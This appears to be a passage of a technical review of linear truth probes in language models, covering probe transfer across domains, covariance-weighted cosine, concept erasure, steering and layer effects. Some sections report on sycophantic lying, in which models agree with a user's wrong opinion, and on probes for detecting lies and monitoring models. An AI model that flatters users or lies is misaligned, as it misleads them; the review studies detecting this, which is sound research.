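Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted to the other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger one. Two Qwen models showed a similar change only with stronger regularisation.

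Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that sycophancy and factual falsehood have more in common than these figures suggest. The evidence comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the heads that respond most strongly to false statements are also among those that respond most strongly when a user states a wrong opinion. Probes fitted to the wrong-opinion prompts had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

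Pandey attributes the lower figures in the earlier study to overfitting, on the grounds that a probe fitted to the full activation vector learns features peculiar to one task, while a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. But Pandey's own transfer figures come from logistic regression on full activation vectors, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The studies also measure different things. Pandey's probe is applied to the end of the prompt and detects that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probe is applied to the model's reply and detects that the model has abandoned its own answer. A model could represent the user's mistake like any other false statement and still represent abandoning its own answer differently.

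Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. One of Pandey's experiments is evidence against a close link between the geometry and sycophancy. Further training reduced sycophancy by 46% in one model and 93% in another, but transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehood hardly changed.

### A cosine weighted by covariance

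Ordinary cosine similarity is misleading for these probes. It is close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs whose probes transfer almost perfectly, such as definitional and empirical truth. It is this low because it includes differences between the probes along directions in which the activations barely vary, and the activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions.

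Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}.$$

They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. Suppose the data have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate, a variance of 1 along the second and no correlation between them. The numerator is then $9 - 1 = 8$, and both square roots are $\sqrt{10}$, so the weighted cosine is 0.8. This is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probes differ only in the sign they give the second coordinate, which contributes little to the variation in either score.

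Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine between the training domain's probe and the test domain's own probe predicts transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The moderate correlation that Azizian and colleagues found between cosine and transfer may therefore reflect the limits of the ordinary cosine more than how the models represent truth.

In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false items in the test domain, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two classes are also equally large and the test domain's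 own probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}.$$

Both quantities rise with $s$ and level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope near the middle is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$.

| $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
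| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The derivation also makes the 0.98 less surprising. A probe that separates the test domain almost perfectly gives nearly the same score to all true items and a different, nearly constant score to all false ones, so its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels. The weighted cosine then measures how well the first probe's scores correlate with those labels, which is close to what AUROC measures. Computing it requires labelled data from the test domain, which could be used to test the probe directly. The measure is therefore useful for explaining transfer, but it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on an unlabelled domain.

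Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found the same relation in three models, at several layers, and for probes that classify gender or perform general language tasks. The $R^2$ was at least 0.93 in all these cases, while for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The relation was weaker for difference-of-means probes ($R^2$ = 0.79), which many truth studies use. In simulations, it also weakened when one class was much larger than the other or when even the best probe separated the classes poorly.

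### Removing shared directions in two stages

Good joint performance is evidence for general directions, but showing that specific ones also exist takes another method. Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection from *Null It Out* (2020). The original method fits a linear classifier, removes its direction from every activation vector, fits another to what is left, and repeats. One removal is rarely enough, because other directions usually carry some of the same information. The new version has two stages:

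1. It fits probes to all the domains together and removes their directions one by one. It then does the same for groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, until probes hardly transfer between domains any more.
2. It fits probes to each domain separately, using only what remains.

The first direction from all the domains together has an accuracy of 0.85 on logical claims and 1.00 on insider trading, with the other domains in between. The next few directions, all perpendicular to it and to each other, also work well in every domain. After the first stage, a probe can still classify its own domain accurately, but most of the remaining directions are close to chance everywhere else. (The paper's counts of the directions removed vary.)

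A single difference between true and false items can yield a series of accurate probes with perpendicular directions, so finding several doesn't necessarily mean that the model has several general truth features. Logistic regression often finds a direction tilted away from the difference of means, as in the background example. If the tilt is 60°, removing that direction leaves $\sin 60° \approx 87\%$ of the gap between the true and false averages, which the next probe can use. Ying and colleagues accept that their method is not ideal for erasing a concept and use it because it supplies many perpendicular directions.

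The second stage has a different weakness. Poor transfer at this stage is partly guaranteed because the first stage removed whatever transferred. The main finding is that each domain still has information about its labels after that removal. But an accidental clue in one dataset would also produce a direction that predicts only that dataset's labels. For instance, if Gemini generated false fictional claims in a characteristic way, a probe could learn the pattern and do well on held-out fictional claims. The experiment therefore shows that dataset-specific directions predict truth labels, but perhaps only some of them represent a specific kind of truth.

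### Erasing one truth type at a time

A second erasure experiment tests for directions that some domains share and others lack. It uses the method from *LEACE* (2023), which changes activations as little as possible while removing their covariance with a label. When the label is true/false, the two classes end up with the same average activation, so no linear probe can separate them.

Ying and colleagues erased one of the five truth types in this way, fitted new probes to every domain, and tested each probe on all the other domains. The accuracy of probes for the erased type fell to chance, as intended, while the other probes still classified their own domains almost perfectly. But those probes now transferred well to some domains and failed on others, depending on both the erased type and the type used for training.

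Suppose definitional, empirical and logical truth share a direction $p$, and definitional and fictional truth share another direction $q$. Erasing logical truth removes $p$. A new probe trained on definitional claims then has to rely on $q$, so it still works on fictional claims but no longer on empirical ones. This pattern would not occur if all domains shared a single direction or if each had a completely separate one.

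The researchers then estimated how much truth information each possible group of domains shares. They looked for the smallest total amount of information, shared and unshared, that would reproduce the transfer results before and after erasure. The estimates were largest for directions shared by three to six domains, rather than for those common to all domains or specific to one.

This estimate is weaker evidence than the erasure results. It assumes that erasing a truth type removes every direction the type shares with another, but making two averages identical removes only one direction. If logical truth used $p$ and a second shared direction, the erasure would remove one combination of the two and leave a second combination intact. The search for the smallest total also favours shared directions, because a direction that serves five domains counts only once. Intermediate directions probably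 exist, but the estimate doesn't reliably show that they carry more truth information than the others.

### Steering with general and specific directions

The last experiment tests whether adding these directions to activations makes a model more accurate. Ying and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions with verified answers. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

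$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

before and after adding a multiple of a truth direction at layer 15.

Most of the 14 specific directions helped slightly, with an average change of +0.05, which raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction hurt, with an average change of −0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7%. The changes were larger when the model was already confident of the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11. They were minimal when it initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering did little to correct the model's mistakes.

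The helpful directions worked mainly by lowering the probability of the wrong answer. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the questions favour the specific directions, most of which come from factual datasets, while the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy. In support of this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The second is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones and does not itself play a part in producing answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

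A test on questions where a user pushes for a wrong answer would help decide between these explanations, because the general direction might have the advantage there. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest and say they change the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. With effects this small, a comparison with random directions of the same length would also be useful.

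Directions that detect other concepts can also fail to control the model's behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a linear direction that, from layer 5 onwards, perfectly separates real names from invented ones. Adding this direction to the activations barely affects whether the model makes up an answer. The direction that makes the model refuse has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.20 with the detection direction in four models of up to 9 billion parameters. Rotating the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% in one test.

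Marks and Tegmark found much stronger effects from their interventions, but they asked the model to label statements true or false, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer it would give to a question. A model may use a general truth direction to classify a statement and rely on other information to recall a fact.

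## Does poor transfer show that there is no shared direction?

A probe fitted to one task can miss a truth direction that all the tasks share, so it is not safe to conclude from poor transfer, as Azizian and colleagues do, that each task has its own. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats the success of a jointly trained probe as evidence for a general direction, but this inference is also unsafe, because such a probe can succeed when the tasks share no direction.

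### What a joint probe can prove

Suppose $k$ tasks have truth directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each of length one and all perpendicular. Within each task, right and wrong answers differ only along that task's own direction. The sum $u_1 + \dots + u_k$ then scores right answers above wrong ones in every task, because the other directions add noise but no systematic difference. Its cosine with each direction is

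$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

or 0.38 for seven tasks.

The extra noise may reduce performance only slightly. If right and wrong answers are 6 standard deviations apart along their own direction, and the noise is the same in every direction, the sum of seven such directions still has an AUROC of 0.95. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe, which did almost as well as seven separate probes, could therefore have found either a shared feature or a sum of separate features.

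A task left out of training can distinguish the two. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum of the other six has an AUROC of 0.5 on the seventh task. Now suppose that all the tasks share a component, so that any two directions have a cosine of $\rho$. The sum of $k$ directions then has a cosine with a new task's direction of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}.$$

The table uses $\rho = 0.3$ and a gap of 4 standard deviations, for which the new task's own probe would have an AUROC of 0.998.

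| Training tasks | Cosine with the new task | AUROC on the new task | AUROC if all directions are perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Even with unlimited training tasks, the cosine would only reach $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A probe trained on other tasks should therefore do worse than the task's own probe even if a shared component exists. Azizian and colleagues found that the best weighted sum of six other probes did worse than the task's own probe, and concluded that the target direction lies outside the space those six span. But a direction can lie outside a space without being perpendicular to it, as in the example above.

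The probes seem to have done better than chance, which is the more relevant benchmark. On held-out tasks, they accepted an average of 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones at the default cut-off.

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on every domain, so transfer between single truth types is better evidence there for a shared direction. *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 after joint training, but these would support a shared direction only where they were measured on datasets left out of the training mixture. Al Zami and colleagues' results on Liars' Bench are from left-out datasets, so they do support a shared direction, though all the datasets concern lying.

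Pooling test data across tasks can also make a joint probe look better than it is. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that error rates differ markedly between the tasks in one popular benchmark, and recommends scoring each task separately. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong in one task and 20% in another of equal size. A probe that only distinguishes the two tasks can have a pooled AUROC of 0.80, even though its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

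### What a low cosine can prove

Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", but two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B typically have a cosine of magnitude $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. The realistic chance level is higher, because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. Two unrelated probes within the same 100 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1. Researchers can measure the chance level directly by repeatedly shuffling the true/false labels, refitting both probes and recording the cosine.

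A cosine can also be low because the probes are noisy. Suppose two researchers each draw 100 right and 100 wrong answers from the same task and compute a difference of means. With 3,584 dimensions, equal noise in all of them and a gap of 4 standard deviations between the class means, the expected cosine between their directions is about 0.18. Both probes would still have AUROCs of about 0.89. The noise in real activations is less evenly spread across dimensions, which should make a difference of means more stable than in this example. Logistic regression with a light penalty can be less stable, but the covariance-weighted cosine reduces this problem.

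Two estimates of the same thing can have a low cosine and still produce similar scores, as in one study of human preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits 941 users into two halves and fits a direction to each half's preferences. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.372, which is nearly orthogonal by the 0.5 standard, but their scores on held-out data correlate at 0.92 and their accuracies differ by 0.2 percentage points.

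The remedy is to check how similar a probe's directions are when it is fitted to different parts of the same data. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) do this for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They repeatedly split their topics into two halves, fit a direction to each half, and average the cosine similarity between the two directions across splits. They keep all the sentences on a topic in the same half, because a topic that appeared in both would inflate the similarity.

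Each half has only half the data, so the average cosine $r$ understates how well two full-sized samples would agree. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. A noise ceiling like Vicidomini's then gives the cosine to expect if tasks $A$ and $B$ had the same direction:

$$g(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{g(r_A)\,g(r_B)}.$$

If the split-half cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, the ceiling is 0.62. An observed cosine of 0.3 between the tasks would suggest a true cosine of about $0.3/0.62 \approx 0.49$. The formula assumes independent errors, and Said and colleagues warn that the ceiling is not a strict limit. In their data, the ceiling was exceeded in all fifteen comparisons between original texts and the same texts translated into English and back.

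Their results show how far agreement and accuracy can diverge. On Yoruba text, Gemma 4 E2B's sentiment directions had a split-half cosine of only 0.101, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. Difference-of-means directions had higher split-half agreement than logistic regression directions in all 23 comparisons. But high agreement can also mislead, as in one model where the most reproducible direction (0.943) was almost identical to a direction for sentence length.

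A low cosine is therefore good evidence for separate directions only if repeated fits of each probe agree with each other much more than with fits of the other probe. Even then, it shows only that the directions differ. Two directions at 60° can still have a large component in common.

### Studies that left tasks out

The largest test on left-out tasks used models from 2023. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 14 kinds and tested them on the other three (short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion). Each item paired an input with a supplied right or wrong answer, so the model did not write its own. The table gives average accuracies for LLaMA2-7b-chat on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

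| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| The 14 other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on many other tasks raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, which could not have happened if the tasks' truth directions were perpendicular. A probe fitted to TruthfulQA alone would have suggested that the tasks share no direction. Adding data from the test task to the larger training set made little difference, although it should have helped most if each task had its own direction. For the difference of means, this is partly because a few extra datasets hardly change an average over more than 40.

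Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, as the shared-component calculation predicts. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, and ten worked about as well as 800. The same method reached 77.1% in Mistral-7B and 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat. Asking LLaMA2-13b-chat whether the answer was correct scored 72.7%, only 1.2 points below the probe.

Two features of the design weaken the case for one truth direction. Liu and colleagues selected the most informative attention heads from across the network and joined their outputs into one long vector, rather than probing the residual stream at one layer, so their hyperplane may combine several signals. Also, where a dataset had no wrong answers, GPT-4 usually wrote them. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style on the training tasks and use it on the test tasks. This can't explain the 82.6% on SciQ, a set of science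 questions that comes with its own wrong options.

Bao and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, from simple statements to compound ones. They trained probes on plain and negated statements about six topics. The probes beat chance on statements joined with "and" or "or", although they did worse with "or" on three topics. The training data covered the facts in these compound statements, so only the logical form was new.

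The probes also worked on MMLU exam questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. Adding five worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and it made almost no difference if three of them were wrong. More surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU generally had lower AUROCs on held-out MMLU questions than probes trained on the simple statements. This would be hard to explain if exam questions had an unrelated truth direction. The simple statements may allow a better estimate of a direction that they share with exam questions, since the model can't reliably answer many of those questions.

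Bao and colleagues then had the model answer TriviaQA questions and used a statement probe to filter its answers. The model got 55.3% of the questions right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. That works out to accepting about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The signal transfers from statements to the model's own answers, but the probe is a weak filter.

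Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provide the main earlier evidence on the other side in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They fitted probes to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models' own answers on ten datasets, including trivia, maths, sentiment and common-sense reasoning. They probed the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached AUROCs of 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on maths.

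Most probes also scored above 0.5 on other datasets. But the transferred probes rarely beat a simple baseline used by Orgad and colleagues, the lowest output score (logit) that the model gave to any token in the answer. Some did when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific truth signals rather than a universal one.

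Their measure makes transfer look slightly better than it is. They replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so a probe that ranked answers exactly backwards would get a perfect score. Probes that do no better than chance would also average slightly above 0.5.

However, failing to beat the baseline doesn't show that there is no shared direction. Output scores and a truth direction could carry overlapping information, and a more direct test would be to check whether adding the probe to the baseline improves predictions. Each probe was also trained on a single dataset, and Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe failed under the same condition.

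### Statement truth and answer correctness

Most of the good transfer results concern statements or supplied answers, and the most negative ones concern answers that the model wrote itself. The division that Azizian and colleagues found between maths and recall, for example, did not appear in Marks and Tegmark's statements. Similarly, Poulis and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.96 when a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements is applied to simple facts. (A probe trained on a second arithmetic set transferred only weakly without instructions in the prompt.)

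Probes trained on correctness labels can pick up signals other than truth. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) probed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question but before they began to answer. The probe predicted whether the coming answer would be right, and it transferred from trivia to other knowledge datasets. Since no answer existed yet, the probe must have detected something like the question's difficulty or the model's confidence. Orgad and colleagues also got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 when they probed Mistral-7B-Instruct at the end of the question. Statement datasets mostly avoid this problem because they include true and false versions of similar facts.

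A model's mistakes can also hide a shared direction. Suppose a model has a shared direction for answers it judges to be right, with a gap of 1 between those it accepts and those it rejects. On an easy task, it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the average gap between right and wrong answers is 0.7. On a hard task, it accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the gap is 0.2. If each task also has its own difficulty cue, with a gap of 0.5 in an unrelated direction, the two differences of means have a cosine of 0.30. The cosine is low because the labels don't match the model's judgments, even though the shared direction is the same in both tasks.

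Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's judgement. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths questions and questions about film actors eight times each. Lu chose one right and one wrong answer per question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct, keeping only confident verdicts. This gives four groups, with average activations

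- $\mu_A$ for right answers that the model endorses,
- $\mu_B$ for right answers that it rejects,
- $\mu_C$ for wrong answers that it endorses,
- $\mu_D$ for wrong answers that it rejects.

The direction for self-judgement averages the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, and the direction for correctness averages the difference between right and wrong ones:

$$w_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right], \qquad w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right].$$

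Lu tested both directions on groups B and C, where judgement and correctness conflict. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models, with each direction scored against its own label.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Films | 0.71–0.93 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Films | Maths | 0.57–0.78 | 0.22–0.44 |
| Maths or films | MMLU or TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.82 | 0.21–0.49 |

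The self-judgement direction transferred in every case, even between maths and recall, while the correctness direction did worse than chance throughout. An ordinary difference-of-means direction between right and wrong answers, fitted without self-judgement labels, also ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones on the other task. The pattern remained after controls for answer probability and length.

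These results don't show that correctness has a separate direction for each task. The correctness direction was also below chance within a single task in seven of eight cases, so the problem was there before any transfer. This may be because, among the answers the model endorsed, it endorsed the right ones more firmly, which would leave some self-judgement in the "correctness" direction. The test set is also unusual because it contains only cases where the model confidently misjudges its own answer.

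A model that mistakes a true answer for a false one can't be expected to represent it as true. If a truth direction represents what the model treats as true, Lu's self-judgement direction is a good candidate for a shared one, though Lu acknowledges that it may instead represent commitment to an answer. But correctness probes can detect information that the model's usual answer doesn't reflect. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some types of question that the model usually answered wrongly.

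The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement between studies, though the studies also differ in their models, prompts and answer formats. Labels don't explain all of the disagreement, because the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* were trained on declarative claims and still failed on expectation-inverted lies, which are also declarative claims.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

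A decisive experiment would change the label while keeping the facts fixed. Researchers could draw facts from a dozen or more tasks, including maths, recall and common-sense reasoning. They could present each fact as a true or false statement, as a question with a supplied answer, and as a question that the model answers itself. Every question would need both a right and a wrong answer, so that difficulty could not predict the label. Researchers would also record whether the model endorses each answer.

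They would then leave out one task at a time, train probes on one, two, four or more of the others, and measure the AUROC within the left-out task. Shuffled labels would give the chance level, and the left-out task's own probe, together with its split-half agreement, would give the ceiling. As training tasks are added, the AUROC should stay at chance if the directions are separate, but rise and then level off below the ceiling if they share a component. The level it reaches would indicate how large the shared component is.

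Finally, they could add the direction learned from the other tasks to activations in the left-out task. If the model uses a shared direction, this should make it accept false answers there. They would again need reversed questions to rule out the possibility that the model has only become more likely to say "yes".

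## Does the arrangement hold across layers, prompts and harder statements?

Most of the experiments so far use activation vectors from one layer and one prompt format. If the arrangement of true and false statements changes with these choices, two studies can find different numbers of truth directions in the same model and both be right. Poulis and colleagues tested whether it does by fitting probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models from 2024 (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B). They varied the prompt and used nine tasks of increasing difficulty.

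| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | recall one fact and negate | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
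| F5 | count twice over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1, A2, A3 | one, two or three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

All the factual tasks use the same knowledge of where cities are, so the harder ones require more steps but not knowledge of rarer facts. False arithmetic answers are off by 1 to 10, which makes them hard to spot without doing the calculation. The probes are logistic regressions on the last token's activation vector. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

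### Truth appears at different depths

Probes for F0 to F3 become almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic, F4 and F5 peak in much later layers. F3 behaves like the recall tasks, probably because the model can check two cities separately without counting.

A probe can be highly accurate at a layer without tracking truth there. An F0 probe is nearly perfect on its own task from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 is close to 0. By the middle layers it classifies both kinds of statement well.

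The two axes of Bürger and colleagues explain this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction $t_G$ for only about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounts for about 0.33, and by layer 16 $t_G$ is ahead. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares give the cosine between the axes for affirmative and negated statements. It is

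$$\frac{0.1 - 0.38}{0.1 + 0.38} \approx -0.58$$

at layer 7 and about 0 at layer 12. A probe fitted to affirmative statements should therefore stop inverting at around layer 12, which is roughly where the inversion disappears. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar rotation, from opposite to aligned, in LLaMA-2-13B.

### Is the two-axis subspace a passing stage?

Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, where the two axes happen to be about equally important. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

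Defenders of the two-axis view can reply that both axes exist at the layer where Bürger and colleagues found them. The team chose that layer because true and false statements were easiest to separate there, and they claimed universality across topics and models rather than layers. Their method also remains usable in later layers, since fitting $t_P$ alongside $t_G$ does little harm if $t_P$ is small.

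The variance shares also don't show whether $t_P$ shrinks after layer 12, because a share can fall when something else grows. Suppose the squared lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ are 1 and 4 at an early layer, and all other differences between true and false statements add 5. The shares are then 0.1 and 0.4. If later layers raise the squared length of $t_G$ to 16 and change nothing else, the shares become 0.64 and 0.16, although $t_P$ is as long as before. This is plausible because what one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Measuring the length of $t_P$ at each layer would show whether the model shrinks $t_P$ or only increases other differences.

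The balance between the axes depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probing layer 7 mainly yields a polarity-sensitive direction, while probing later layers yields something close to Marks and Tegmark's single direction. This resolves much of the conflict between the two views, at least for simple facts about cities.

### Choosing a layer, or using all of them

Bürger and colleagues used a measure of separation to choose a layer. In the data of Poulis and colleagues, this measure peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is the best place to look for every kind of truth.

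Picking the best layer for each dataset can make a probe look better than it is. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini estimated this effect for 45 pairs of common facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the truth labels were shuffled, the best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588, and 5% of the shuffles gave more than 0.664. With the correct labels, the AUROC was 0.938 at layer 16, far above that range, but a modest score at a layer chosen this way may come from the search alone.

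Another option is to avoid choosing. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, classify answers by how activations change from layer to layer. For each token, they take the displacement

$$d_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. They feed the displacements for all tokens and layers into an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The inputs are benchmark questions, each followed by a candidate answer. Simpler measures, such as the size of each displacement or how sharply the path bends, did not predict correctness consistently.

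The table gives average accuracy (%) in Llama 3.1 8B on the eight benchmarks that each classifier was not trained on. The columns show the training data.

| Classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| LSTM, all layers, last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
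| Network that ignores the order of displacements | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM on displacements, all layers and tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM on raw activations, all layers and tokens | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

At a single layer, the LSTM does no better than a linear probe, so most of the gain comes from combining layers. The results of Poulis and colleagues would lead us to expect this. If truth becomes readable at different depths in different tasks, a classifier that reads every layer should transfer better than one that reads only a middle layer.

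It is less clear that the changes matter more than the activations themselves. Raw activations did better than the changes with one training set, about equally well with another and worse with the third. The two contain nearly the same information, because adding up the changes gives back every activation vector except the starting one.

One result inflates the displacement classifier's most favorable comparison with the linear probe. After training on ARC-Challenge, the displacement classifier scores 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, while the same kind of classifier trained on BoolQ itself scores only 85.1%. Damirchi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Without BoolQ, the lead over the linear probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

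The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters and takes input from every layer, while the linear probe takes only one vector, so these results don't show that truth needs a nonlinear code. It would be fairer to compare the LSTM with a linear probe trained on the concatenated activations from all layers.

### Asking the model to judge

The standard setup gives the model a bare statement, with no instruction to judge whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with four wordings of a prompt that asks for a judgment, such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes fitted under different instructions had similar directions, but these had low cosine similarity with the directions for bare statements. With instructions, truth also became readable at a later layer in arithmetic and in the counting tasks.

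A probe fitted to bare arithmetic statements lost much of its accuracy on the same statements with instructions added, mainly at the layers where truth first appears in the bare statements. For F0 and F1, the loss was confined to a few layers. The probes for simple facts therefore mostly transfer, even though their directions have low cosine similarity. This can happen when probes differ only along directions in which the activations barely vary.

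The instructions also improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on arithmetic had only limited success on simple facts without the instructions, but with them, probes trained on any of the three arithmetic sets classified F0 to F2 almost perfectly. Asking for a judgment may lead the model to complete a check it would otherwise do only partly, and to store the result in the same place across tasks.

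Two control prompts tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. One added random words before the statement, the other added an instruction to read the sentence, and both ended in "Answer:". With the random words, the layer-by-layer pattern was almost the same as for bare statements. The reading instruction changed the pattern but did not produce the same gain in transfer. The request to judge therefore seems to matter. However, bare statements end in a full stop and the others in the colon after "Answer", so the probes probably use different tokens, which could explain part of the change in direction.

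The benefit also depends on the model family. In the Gemma models, instructions mainly improved how well probes trained on counting classified simple facts, while the gain from arithmetic occurred in the Llama models.

### Adding context

Real prompts often contain background material, such as a retrieved article. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured how such material changes truth vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, the truth vector is the difference between the activations for the true and the false response. They measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage, and the ratio of their squared lengths.

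The two vectors are nearly perpendicular in early layers. In Llama and Mistral they start to converge around layer 9 and are closest near layer 15. In the two smaller models they converge later and are closest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reaches zero, and with some datasets it grows again in the later layers. Passages that contradict what the model has learned cause more rotation than passages that agree with it. In Llama's final layer, they turned the vector 13° to 22° further than irrelevant or meaningless text did.

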